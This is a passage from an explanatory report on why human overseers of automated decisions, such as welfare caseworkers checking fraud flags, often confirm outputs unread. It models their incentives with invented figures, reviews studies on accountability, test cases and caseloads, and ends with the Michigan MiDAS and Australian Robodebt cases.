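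Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20.2 seconds on an application. Those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds more, while those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with none. The difference between the two AI groups fits the model, since people spent less time when the AI was better. But recruiters with the 85% AI were no quicker than those without AI, so "falling asleep" is a strong term for what happened. The weaker AI may have slowed people down because they disagreed with it more often and had to think about why. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of clicks to reveal parts of an application, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

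The evidence on accuracy is weaker. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) gives estimates, taken from Dell'Acqua's results, that recruiters made the right decision in 72.3% of cases without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better than those with the stronger one only on a ten-point score that also counted how confident they were, and that difference was borderline significant.

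Collins points out that the recruiters would have done better by always accepting the 85% AI's advice, since their changes lowered accuracy from 85% to 74%. He also notes that the instructions described the tools differently, for example as having performed "very well" or "well", so this wording, rather than the accuracy figures, may have changed people's behaviour. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

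The experiment varied only the AI and how it was described. All the recruiters could earn the same bonus, so the experiment cannot show how they would have responded to a greater chance of being caught or a larger loss.

### Conscience and the sense of responsibility

The model so far leaves out that most caseworkers don't want to take away a family's income by mistake. Suppose the caseworker would give up €300 of her own money to avoid doing so. At the 2% error rate, this adds €4.20 per claim to her benefit from reading, bringing it to €5.60, just above her cost of €5.50. Since €300 is only 3% of the household's €10,000 loss, even modest concern for the household can make up for weak supervision. Better software weakens this motive too, because when only 0.5% of flags are wrong, she would have to value avoiding each mistake at about €1,470 for reading to be worthwhile.

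An overseer's conscience also depends on whether she sees the outcome as her own doing. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone online. Each watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as a camera failure. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was among those left. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for it.

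People with a single option felt less responsible than those in the other groups, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from one another, so having any choice at all mattered more than the number of options. The single-option group made better decisions during the first nine flights, since the AI had already removed every wrong answer. They could have rejected the remaining action, but participants across all groups did this in only 44 of 2,800 decisions.

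Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that participants' views of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change between conditions. In their results, they report no significant difference for the developer, but they do report a statistically significant difference for the AI between the groups with one option and six, which contradicts the abstract.

The participants were not trained overseers, the crash had no real consequences, and the responsibility ratings came after the task. So the experiment cannot show whether people who feel less responsible check less carefully the next time, though that is a reasonable guess. A caseworker whose screen offers only a "confirm" button may blame the software for a wrongful stop, and she would be largely right, because she had no real power to prevent it. An employer who wants to rely partly on her conscience has to give her a choice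 that affects the outcome.

In Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, people who imagined working with an AI took on more responsibility than those who imagined working with a human. This seems to conflict with Faas and colleagues' findings, but Faas and colleagues compared people who could choose with people who couldn't, rather than an AI partner with a human one. Working with an AI may increase a person's sense of responsibility as long as she still has something to decide.

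### The cost of an override that proves wrong

Reading a file also creates a new risk for the caseworker, because she will sometimes reject a flag that was right. Suppose this happens in one careful check out of 100. The office audits rejected flags more closely than confirmed ones, so there is a 20% chance that the mistake comes back to her, again at a loss of €2,000. That adds €4.00 to the expected cost of each check. The condition for reading becomes:

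AI error rate × added chance of catching an error × (tracing chance × personal loss + value of a clear conscience) > cost of extra time + expected cost of wrong overrides

If the overseer minds each mistake as much as losing €300, reading costs her €9.50 and confirming the flag unread costs her €5.60, so she confirms it unread. If she didn't mind mistakes at all, reading would cost her €4.00 even if it took no time, compared with €1.40 for confirming unread. She could lower the risk by rejecting only flags that are plainly wrong, but she would then catch fewer errors.

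Wrong overrides also cost the public money. If each one lets €5,000 of fraud continue, and one check in 100 leads to one, the average value of a check falls by €50, from €140 to €90. Wrong overrides may also be common. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) estimated that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than chance. A little reluctance to override can therefore be useful. The problem in the welfare office is that the overseer's reluctance comes from how the office audits and is unrelated to how often her overrides are wrong.

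Professional tennis can show how people respond when one kind of mistake becomes more awkward than another. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a line call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system, then reconstructs where the ball landed and shows the result on a large screen. Here the machine checks the human rather than the reverse, but the officials face a choice like the caseworker's because they know that some of their mistakes will be exposed. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) could compare 109 men's singles matches without review with 589 matches with it.

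Officials became more likely to call close balls in. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it. Almog and colleagues attribute this to what happens after a successful challenge. Correcting a mistaken "in" call usually settles the point, but a mistaken "out" call stops the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Within matches, officials also adjusted their close calls to avoid repeating the type of mistake that Hawk-Eye had just overturned, especially after a mistaken "out" call.

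Review had no clear effect on how careful umpires were overall. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but this could easily be due to chance. Some weaker evidence suggested that umpires improved on shots other than serves. These shots are slower, so attention can help more. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), concluded that umpires had lowered their overall mistake rate. The November 2026 revision no longer claims this, but it also finds no sign that umpires became careless because the machine would correct them.

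Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and the data describe whole crews rather than individual officials. The shift towards "in" calls also appears when Almog and colleagues compare only tournaments observed both with and without review, though the estimate is less precise. They also cite consistent evidence from baseball, where Michopoulos and colleagues found in 2026 that umpires changed their thresholds within games when challenges came mostly from one side.

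For the welfare office, the tennis results suggest that exposing more mistakes may change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. If the office audits only rejected flags, it should expect more confirmations. This matters because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Almog and colleagues calculate that, if both kinds of remaining error do equal harm and remedies are free, review is worth about 32% more than one would estimate by assuming that officials' calls stayed the same. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, review is worth less than that assumption would imply.

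### Recommendations as cover

An overseer may also lose less from a mistake if she followed the machine, because she can point to its advice. Suppose the software displays "stop payment" instead of just "high risk", and this halves what the caseworker loses if the office traces a wrong confirmation to her. Her gain from reading falls from €1.40 to €0.70. The advice doesn't protect her if she wrongly rejects the flag.

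In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) looked for such an effect in the decisions Kentucky judges made about bail between 2011 and 2013. The judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, but the state still calculated the risk in the same way. If judges used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

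Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the change. Decisions not to require money bail rose by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk group. Part of that increase arose because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which she estimates they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that for cases near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation itself increased these decisions by 30–40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points in cases where people with no risk factors faced minor charges and the risk level gave judges no new information.

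Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it. An earlier version of the paper, published in 2024, called this "reputational cover". But she observed judges' decisions and did not measure blame. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or followed it because it was the easiest option. The study is strong evidence that advice changes decisions even when it adds no information, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason.

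Judges' behavior around elections also suggests that they think about blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a competitive partisan election, judges facing the vote were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. This makes sense if voters notice a crime by someone a judge released but never learn that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Greater scrutiny seems to have led judges to make the choice that was safer for them, without noticeably improving their decisions.

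Following a machine can also look bad. Almog and colleagues cite two 2025 experiments by Almog. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations out of concern for their image, even when nobody's opinion affected their pay. In the other, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Whether a recommendation protects an overseer from blame probably depends on what her superiors admire. A welfare office that treats every override as a deviation makes agreeing easier to defend, while a hospital that values independent judgment may give a doctor a reason to disagree. Agreeing may also protect overseers less than people expect, since observers in Awad and Levine's crash experiments blamed the machine less when a human had also made a mistake.

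### Estimating the numbers for a real post

An office can replace most of the invented numbers with its own. It can estimate the error rate by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of flags, including ones that caseworkers confirmed. Appeals alone would underestimate the rate, because many people who lose a payment never appeal. The office can also have colleagues check the same files both quickly and in full, to learn how much a careful check adds, how long it takes and how often it leads to a wrong rejection. Test cases with known errors, discussed in the next section, can serve the same purpose.

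Estimating the chance that an error is traced to the caseworker takes more work. The office needs to know how many wrong confirmations there were last year, which it can roughly estimate from the sample, and how many of them someone raised with the caseworker. It needs the same figures for wrong rejections. If it followed up one wrong rejection in five but only one wrong confirmation in 20, the caseworkers have probably noticed the difference.

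These estimates also need updating when the technology changes. Much of the field evidence comes from systems far simpler than those of 2026. Kentucky's judges had a risk score, and the recruiters had prediction algorithms that software engineers had built for an earlier experiment. The HBS AI Institute has since presented the recruiter study as relevant to AI agents that write code and manage inboxes, but the recruiters only saw recommendations about job applicants. An agent that produces a long report may make fewer mistakes, and its work may take far longer to check. Both changes would weaken an overseer's motive to check carefully, but none of these studies measured by how much.

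The caseworker's beliefs about these numbers matter more than the numbers themselves. If the office traced and discussed several wrong confirmations last year but told only the people concerned, everyone else may still assume that nobody looks for them. The office can ask staff in an anonymous survey how often they think a missed error is traced to them and what they expect to happen when it is. If their answers are far below the office's figures, the office is paying for supervision that has little effect on how carefully they read.

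## Choosing what overseers are rewarded for and held to account for

Once the welfare office knows roughly how many wrong flags its caseworkers catch, and what they expect to happen when they miss one, it can try to change both. It can ask them to explain their decisions, pay them for accuracy, plant test cases among the real claims, add a second reviewer or redesign the job. All of these can give a caseworker more reason to read the file, but most can also encourage her just to appear careful.

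### Process and outcome accountability

Under process accountability, a caseworker who reviews a flagged claim has to justify how she reached her decision, for example by explaining which records she compared. Under outcome accountability, her superiors judge her by how the decision turned out, so she has to answer for whether the payment should have stopped.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe a sometimes bitter argument over whether to hold employees accountable for how they work or for the results. Those who favour process say that employees control how they work but not how everything turns out, so rewarding results partly rewards luck. Those who favour outcomes reply that process rules become rituals, because employees can follow the approved steps and then say they did all they could. If the welfare office judged a caseworker by outcomes,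 it would punish her for missing wrong flags that even a careful reader would miss. But if it only checks whether she opened the file, she can open it without reading it.

Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which it made people search more thoroughly for information, estimate probabilities better and put less money into failing projects. One explanation is that people who answer for results become too anxious to think flexibly. Another is that they know they must be right but get no guidance on how. The advantage of process accountability may depend on the task. In one of the cited studies, outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at judging how a large amount of information fits together. Comparing a flag with an address record is closer to a simple analytical task, while deciding whether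 a household's account of itself is believable is closer to the other kind.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will answer to someone they respect, whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. Someone who cannot guess what her audience wants to hear has to think of objections herself. If the caseworker knows that her team leader dislikes overrides, she can skip that and prepare a justification for confirming the flag.

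That condition weakens the laboratory evidence for process accountability. As Patil and colleagues point out, participants in most of the experiments did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good. Employees usually do know, and they may follow an approved procedure even when it is a bad one. People under process accountability may also have felt more respected, because they usually expected an interview about their thinking, while some of those under outcome accountability only received a bonus for good results.

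A ten-month forecasting tournament randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different forms of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy (outcome accountability) beat those who answered for their reasoning (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for both were also more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning. But a forecaster eventually learns whether the event happened, whereas a caseworker who confirms a wrong flag usually hears nothing more about it.

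Studies of people working with automated aids also have mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly test scenarios. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this emerged only in a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reported a better result from a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

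Accountability can also make people rely less on evidence. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, creative staff who had to account for their predictions gave research less weight than those who did not. Accountability also made participants more confident, whether or not they were right.

It makes sense for the welfare office to ask staff about their process on ordinary claims, and to judge outcomes only where it knows the right answer and the file contained enough to find it. The person who asks about process should not have a known preference for confirming or rejecting. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), which discusses intelligence analysts, notes that even within a single office, the people an analyst answers to can differ in status, in how adversarial they are and in whether the analyst knows their views beforehand.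 A policy that says only to hold staff accountable is therefore too vague.

### Reports on overrides

Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring a written explanation only when a caseworker rejects a flag can discourage justified overrides. The invented numbers from the previous section show how sure the caseworker would have to be that a flag was wrong before rejecting it was in her own interest.

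Let p be the probability, in her judgment after reading the file, that the flag is wrong. If she confirms a wrong flag, there is a 5% chance that the office traces the mistake to her and she loses €2,000, so confirming has an expected cost of €100 × p. If she rejects a sound flag, the chance is 20%, so rejecting has an expected cost of €400 × (1 − p). Rejecting is the safer choice for her only when:

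100p > 400(1 − p), which means p > 80%

The public would want the caseworker to reject flags at a much lower probability of error. In the example, a wrongly stopped payment does €10,000 of harm and a missed fraud costs €5,000, so rejecting a flag is better for the people affected whenever p, the probability that the flag is wrong, is above one third. But her own interest is to confirm a flag even if she thinks it is 60% likely to be wrong. Her conscience narrows the gap. If she would give up €300 to avoid wrongly stopping a payment, her threshold for rejecting a flag falls from 80% to 50%.

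Suppose that each rejection also requires a 20-minute report, which costs her €10 at the earlier rate of €0.50 per minute. If her conscience plays no part, this raises her threshold only from 80% to 82%. If the reports also help her team leader find 40% of wrong rejections instead of 20%, her threshold rises to 90%. Most of the increase in this example comes from the extra scrutiny of rejections rather than the time spent writing. A shorter form would therefore not solve the problem if somebody still examined every rejection and almost no confirmations.

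The office could correct this by asking for reasons for confirmations too. If it examined confirmations and rejections closely enough to find 20% of the mistakes in each, the caseworker's threshold would fall to 50% even if she had no concern for the claimant. But a careful caseworker in the example confirms 974 of every 1,000 flags and rejects 26, of which 16 are wrong and 10 are sound. At five minutes each, giving reasons for the confirmations would take her about 81 hours.

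The office could instead ask caseworkers about a random sample of their approvals, and warn them before they decide a claim that it may be picked. Caseworkers will soon learn which sentence satisfies whoever reads their answers. They can write "File checked, no discrepancies" without reading the file, so the office should ask for a specific detail that is in the file but not on the screen that shows the flag.

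Even then, written explanations may not improve overseers' judgment. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which participants had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. This made them less confident but changed neither their accuracy nor how they reached their judgments. Asking overseers to explain approvals is worthwhile even so, because it removes a penalty on disagreement.

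### Pay, feedback and targets

A bonus for overall accuracy would hardly reward careful reading, because most flags are sound. A caseworker who only glances at 1,000 claims misses 18 wrong flags and, if she never rejects a sound one, is right 98.2% of the time. If she reads carefully, she misses 4 wrong flags but rejects 10 sound ones, so she is right 98.6% of the time. Careful reading gives her four more correct decisions but costs her €5,500, so the bonus would have to exceed €1,300 per correct decision to cover her loss.

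The office could instead pay caseworkers for each justified override. This would give them a reason to look for wrong flags, but also to reject doubtful ones and argue afterwards that the override was justified. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed, and paying for overrides would add to that temptation.

Experiments with current AI systems are another reason for modest expectations. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer without critically examining it. They treat AI as a third system of thought that people use alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the paper reports three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials.

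Participants did much better when the AI was accurate than when it was faulty. Shaw and Nave report an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.81, which is about the difference between getting 30% and 70% of answers right. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after mistakes, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked.

The third experiment offered participants payment for individual answers, together with feedback. This changed their overall performance, but a faulty AI still lowered their accuracy. The gains from the incentives were larger when the AI was accurate. This weakens the case for paying overseers to be careful, because an organisation needs an overseer most when the AI is wrong. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show what either would have done alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly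 reports that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance even when accuracy was rewarded.

People were more likely to follow the AI if they trusted AI more, enjoyed demanding thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An employer could consider these traits when choosing overseers, but the findings are associations, and traits that predict how people answer reasoning problems may matter less for someone who has handled benefit claims for ten years.

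An experimenter can also tell participants immediately whether they were right, but the welfare office does not know which of today's flags are wrong. It may therefore judge caseworkers by a number it does have, such as how often they agree with the software. Suppose it expects at least 99% agreement. A careful caseworker who catches 16 wrong flags in 1,000 misses the target even if she never rejects a sound flag, while a colleague who glances at the screen and catches two meets it.

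Reports about nH Predict describe a target of this type. The algorithm estimates how long a patient in the United States will need care after leaving hospital, and managers reportedly gave staff targets for staying close to its estimate. A human check is useful when a patient recovers more slowly than the algorithm expected, but an employee who notices this and argues for a longer stay worsens her own figures. Even if she has the authority to depart from the estimate, she may be unable to do so often.

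Agreement figures can help find problems. A sudden drop may mean the software has got worse, and a caseworker who rejects far more flags than her colleagues may be careless or the only one reading the files. The office has to open the files to know which. If it rewards people based on the figure instead, it gives them a reason to hide the information it needs to find these problems.

### Test cases with known errors

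An office can mix real cases with test cases for which it knows the right answer. Airports do this in X-ray screening, where software inserts the image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and checks whether the screener reports it. In the welfare office, a test case would be an invented claim with a wrong flag and a file that shows why the flag is wrong.

Suppose that 3% of the claims in the caseworker's queue are tests, and that missing one has a consequence worth €300 to her. Out of 1,000 claims, 30 are tests. At a glance she catches 10% of them, or 3, and by reading she catches 80%, or 24. Reading therefore saves her 21 misses:

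3% × (80% − 10%) × €300 = €6.30 per claim

A check was already worth about €1.40 to her because the office might trace a real mistake to her, so it is now worth about €7.70 in total. The extra time costs her €5.50, so reading is worthwhile unless she also faces the €4.00 expected cost of wrongly rejecting sound flags, which raises her total cost to €9.50. In that case, the office would have to reduce that risk as well, or rely on her conscience to make up the remaining gap of about €1.80.

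The great advantage of the €6.30 is that the tests remain worth as much to the caseworker even when better software weakens her other motive to read. The main burden on the office is time, since reading 30 test files for an extra 11 minutes each takes five and a half hours per 1,000 claims.

Telling staff that the system makes mistakes is cheaper, but it may not be enough. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students flew simulated flights. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Their gauges were always right, and they knew the aid was sometimes wrong. On average, they thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The correlations in the report suggest that those who expected more wrong instructions followed fewer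 of them, although the report's summary states the opposite.

If the invented claimants all have odd names or applied in the same week, caseworkers will learn to recognise the tests at a glance and catch them without reading the files. On the numbers above, and leaving aside the risk of wrong rejections, reading stops being worthwhile for a caseworker once she can recognise a little over a third of the tests. The office can reduce this risk by building the tests from errors found in past appeals and audits, with the personal details changed, and by replacing them regularly. Otherwise staff may learn to spot one kind of error, such as outdated addresses, and ignore everything else.

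If the tests include only wrong flags, a caseworker could also pass by rejecting every flag, and the office will teach its staff to be suspicious rather than careful. The tests therefore need to include sound flags, so that wrong rejections count as errors too.

Resentment may be harder to avoid. Even a careful reader misses 6 of the 30 tests, and at €300 each she would lose €1,800 for just over a month's work. No office could reasonably deduct that from her pay, and she would have good reason to see it as a trap. But her incentive comes from the difference between reading and glancing, so the office can forgive the misses it expects from a careful reader and keep most of the effect. The penalty could also be something other than money, such as a second look at her other claims or a day of training, provided she minds it about as much as losing €300.

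A small number of tests also limits what the office can conclude about one person. With 30 tests, the margin of error around a catch rate of 80% is roughly 14 percentage points. That many tests can distinguish a careful reader from someone who only glances at the files, but can't rank two careful readers. If almost everyone misses the same test, the office should change the file or the screen, because disciplining staff would only teach them that they can be blamed for missing something almost nobody could find.

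Staff should know that some claims are tests, but not which ones. The office should reveal each test as soon as the caseworker has decided, because prompt feedback helps her learn and an invented claim must never lead to a letter or a stopped payment.

### A second reviewer

If one overseer may not look carefully, an employer might assign two, as Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires for remote biometric identification. If two caseworkers each catch 80% of wrong flags and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%.

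But people often make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites experiments by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. When the task was watching a screen for brief flashes, the groups made more than twice as many errors. If sharing the work reduces each caseworker's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the pair catches 75% of wrong flags, fewer than one caseworker would catch alone. The pair does better only if each caseworker still catches more than about 55%.

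Skitka tested whether adding a second person helped, using 144 students. Of these, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew the simulated aircraft while the other helped to monitor it and solved multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either count.

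The same experiment compared other ways of getting people to check. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, nor did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Participants who were taught the typical errors people make with automated aids, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those who had only learned that they could verify them. The training did not help participants notice events that the aid failed to announce. This suggests that showing the caseworker examples of how her colleagues were misled would be more useful than reminding her again to check.

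The students in each pair worked side by side on the same flight, so the experiment does not test the separate confirmation that Article 14(5) requires. Separation matters because it changes how much of the checking each person can leave to the other. Suppose a second caseworker catches 80% of the first one's misses and corrects them without reporting them. The chance that the office traces a miss to the first caseworker falls from 5% to 1%, and her gain from reading falls from €1.40 to €0.28. The second caseworker also has little to find, because a careful first reader wrongly confirms only about 4 flags in 1,000.

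Now suppose that neither caseworker sees the other's decision, and that the office records and settles every disagreement. If the first caseworker loses something worth €300 for each miss that the second exposes, her gain from reading rises to €3.64. The second review then serves as a test case, without the office having to invent one. This only works if the office examines the file in each disagreement. If it simply sides with whoever agreed with the software, both caseworkers will learn to confirm the software's output.

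Two reviewers also can't catch an error if neither has the information to detect it. If the file contains the same outdated address as the flag, a second signature adds no protection for the claimant, but it gives the office another person to blame. Because double review takes twice as much staff time, an office handling benefit claims might reserve it for a random sample and for decisions that would leave a household without income.

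### Job design

The methods so far are for people who avoid careful reading unless they have a reason to do it. An employer can also try to make the work less unpleasant. In the effort model, this makes each minute of careful reading less of a burden, so a smaller reward or a weaker conscience is enough to motivate it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists, held to learn how oversight feels to those who do it. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They knew an AI had assigned the points and that university rules required a human to check them. They then discussed their experiences and, in a second session, designed a better interface on paper.

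Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was strong or weak and look for undeserved points there, to make sure borderline cases were graded fairly, or to concentrate on tests that were easy and pleasant to grade. They wanted to know their responsibilities clearly, understand something of how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers as well as with the AI. Research on work design links good work to stimulation, mastery, autonomy, good relations and tolerable demands. Faas and colleagues combined this research with what participants wanted to produce twelve considerations for designing an interface.

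The workshops are good evidence of what frustrates overseers, but they cannot show that a more satisfying job leads to fewer missed errors. Choosing tests that are pleasant to grade, an approach participants liked, could even make things worse, because those tests are not necessarily the ones with mistakes, and if all overseers choose them, nobody checks the others. Looking for the AI's known weaknesses is more promising, although it will miss new kinds of error unless overseers also check some outputs at random.

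The order in which the caseworker sees information is also part of the job's design. Sterz and colleagues discuss showing people the AI's output only after they have formed their own view, because a high risk score draws attention to whatever supports it. A caseworker who must record her findings from the file before seeing the score can't simply confirm it at a glance. According to Sterz and colleagues, people tend to like such systems less. The systems also take longer to use, so an office that introduces one without reducing the number of claims may only get hasty first judgments.

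Conflicting duties can undo an overseer's motivation to correct an AI system. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must choose the best applicants and also watch for unfairness in the AI that ranks them. If she can only correct the unfairness by inviting applicants who look weaker, every correction counts against her as a recruiter. A caseworker faces a similar conflict if her yearly assessment depends on how much money the office reclaims. The office could remove the conflict by giving one of her two tasks to someone else or by no longer counting reclaimed money in her assessment, but not by making the screen more engaging.

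### Effects and warning signs

| Instrument | What it can do | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Process accountability | Gives the overseer a reason to read and protects her when a careful decision turns out badly | Explanations all sound alike, or match what the team leader is known to prefer |
| Outcome accountability | Rewards finding errors when the right answer is known | Staff answer for errors that the file did not reveal |
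| Override reports | Show why staff disagree with the system | Overrides fall after the form appears, while the share of wrong outputs stays the same |
| Reasons for a sample of approvals | Remove the penalty on disagreement | Staff paste the same sentence into every form |
| Pay and feedback | May improve performance in general, but do not remove the effect of faulty AI | Bonuses go to people who almost never disagree |
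| Agreement figures | Help managers find cases to investigate | Managers turn the figure into a target |
| Test cases | Keep up the motive to check when real errors are rare | Staff catch nearly all tests but few of the errors that audits find, or reject sound flags to be safe |
| Training on typical errors | Helps people resist wrong instructions, less so notice what the system leaves out | Staff can describe automation bias but still miss the tests |
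| Second reviewer | Catches some errors that the first person missed and makes those misses visible | The two almost never disagree, or the office always sides with the system |
| Better job design | Lowers the effort of checking and keeps people interested | Staff like the work more but catch no more errors |

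## Setting caseloads and recognising rubber-stamping

Rewards and test cases influence a caseworker only if she has time to read the file. In the welfare office, a glance at a flag takes about one minute and a careful check takes 12, so she can do 35 careful checks in a 420-minute working day. If the office sets a quota of 60, she has an average of seven minutes per flag and must cut some checks short, however much she wants to do them well.

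### What a quota of 60 does

One way to meet the quota is to read some files in full and glance at the rest. If she reads x files in full:

12x + (60 − x) = 420, which gives x ≈ 33

She only glances at the other 27. In the earlier example she catches 80% of wrong flags when she reads the file and 10% when she glances at it, so with this mixture she catches about 48%. If 20 of 1,000 flags are wrong, she now confirms about 10 of them instead of 4. Neither a bonus nor a disciplinary hearing can protect the six additional households, because she doesn't have time to read every file.

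She could also spend seven minutes on every file. If her chance of finding a mistake rises steadily with reading time, she again catches about 48%. But if the decisive record is usually the last one she opens, seven minutes may be hardly better than one minute. She would then catch more mistakes by reading half the files properly, though she would have to choose which households to neglect.

The number of people an office needs follows from the same figures:

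caseworkers needed = flags per day × minutes per careful check ÷ minutes each caseworker has

Checking 60 flags a day at 12 minutes each takes 720 minutes, which is the work of about 1.7 caseworkers with 420 minutes each. An office where seven people each handle 60 flags a day would therefore need 12 people. Even 12 is optimistic, since nobody spends all 420 minutes on files. If phone calls and meetings take an hour a day, a caseworker can do 30 careful checks, and a quota of 60 leaves her six minutes for each.

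A manager who sets a quota of 60 has in effect decided that some files will go unread, but the caseworker's name is on every confirmation. The quota encourages rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without examining them. Rubber-stamping does not explain every failure of automated government, because in two of the best-known cases the authorities had removed the human check.

### Michigan and Australia: no human check

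Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to work without human oversight. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and 93% of those the state re-examined were wrong. The agency has acknowledged that MiDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people while nobody was checking its findings. Many people had to pay money back.

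Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 further findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency upheld 7,582 of the first 14,454 and overturned the other 6,872 (47.5%).

The two groups contained different cases, and the state had reviewed only part of each when it published these figures, so the difference between 93% and 47.5% is not a reliable measure of the benefit of human review. The reasons for the reversals are more informative. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as if she earned about $460 every week, including the weeks without work, so her honest claim looks like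 fraud.

An employee who read the whole file but followed the agency's own averaging method would have reached the same wrong finding, so more time per case would not have prevented this error. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. About 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases reviewed, did not involve averaging, and closer reading might have prevented some of those.

Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings in Michigan. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), by the end of its review of fraud cases the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million and the governor had appointed new leaders. The agency had no caseworker to blame for the fully automated findings. Dale (2023), a later director of the agency, blamed many of the problems on the software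 and noted that a previous governor's administration had introduced it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake between 2015 and 2019. It took people's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, but under Robodebt the agency sent people a letter and left them to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government conceded in court in 2019 that debts based on averaging had no legal basis, and it later repaid the money. In 2023, a royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials more harshly than frontline staff.

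Both governments had to put people back into the decision and correct the rule, because overseers applying the uncorrected rule would have approved the averages. Telling overseers to concentrate would not have solved either government's problem.

### Poland, Spain and the Netherlands: staff who could disagree

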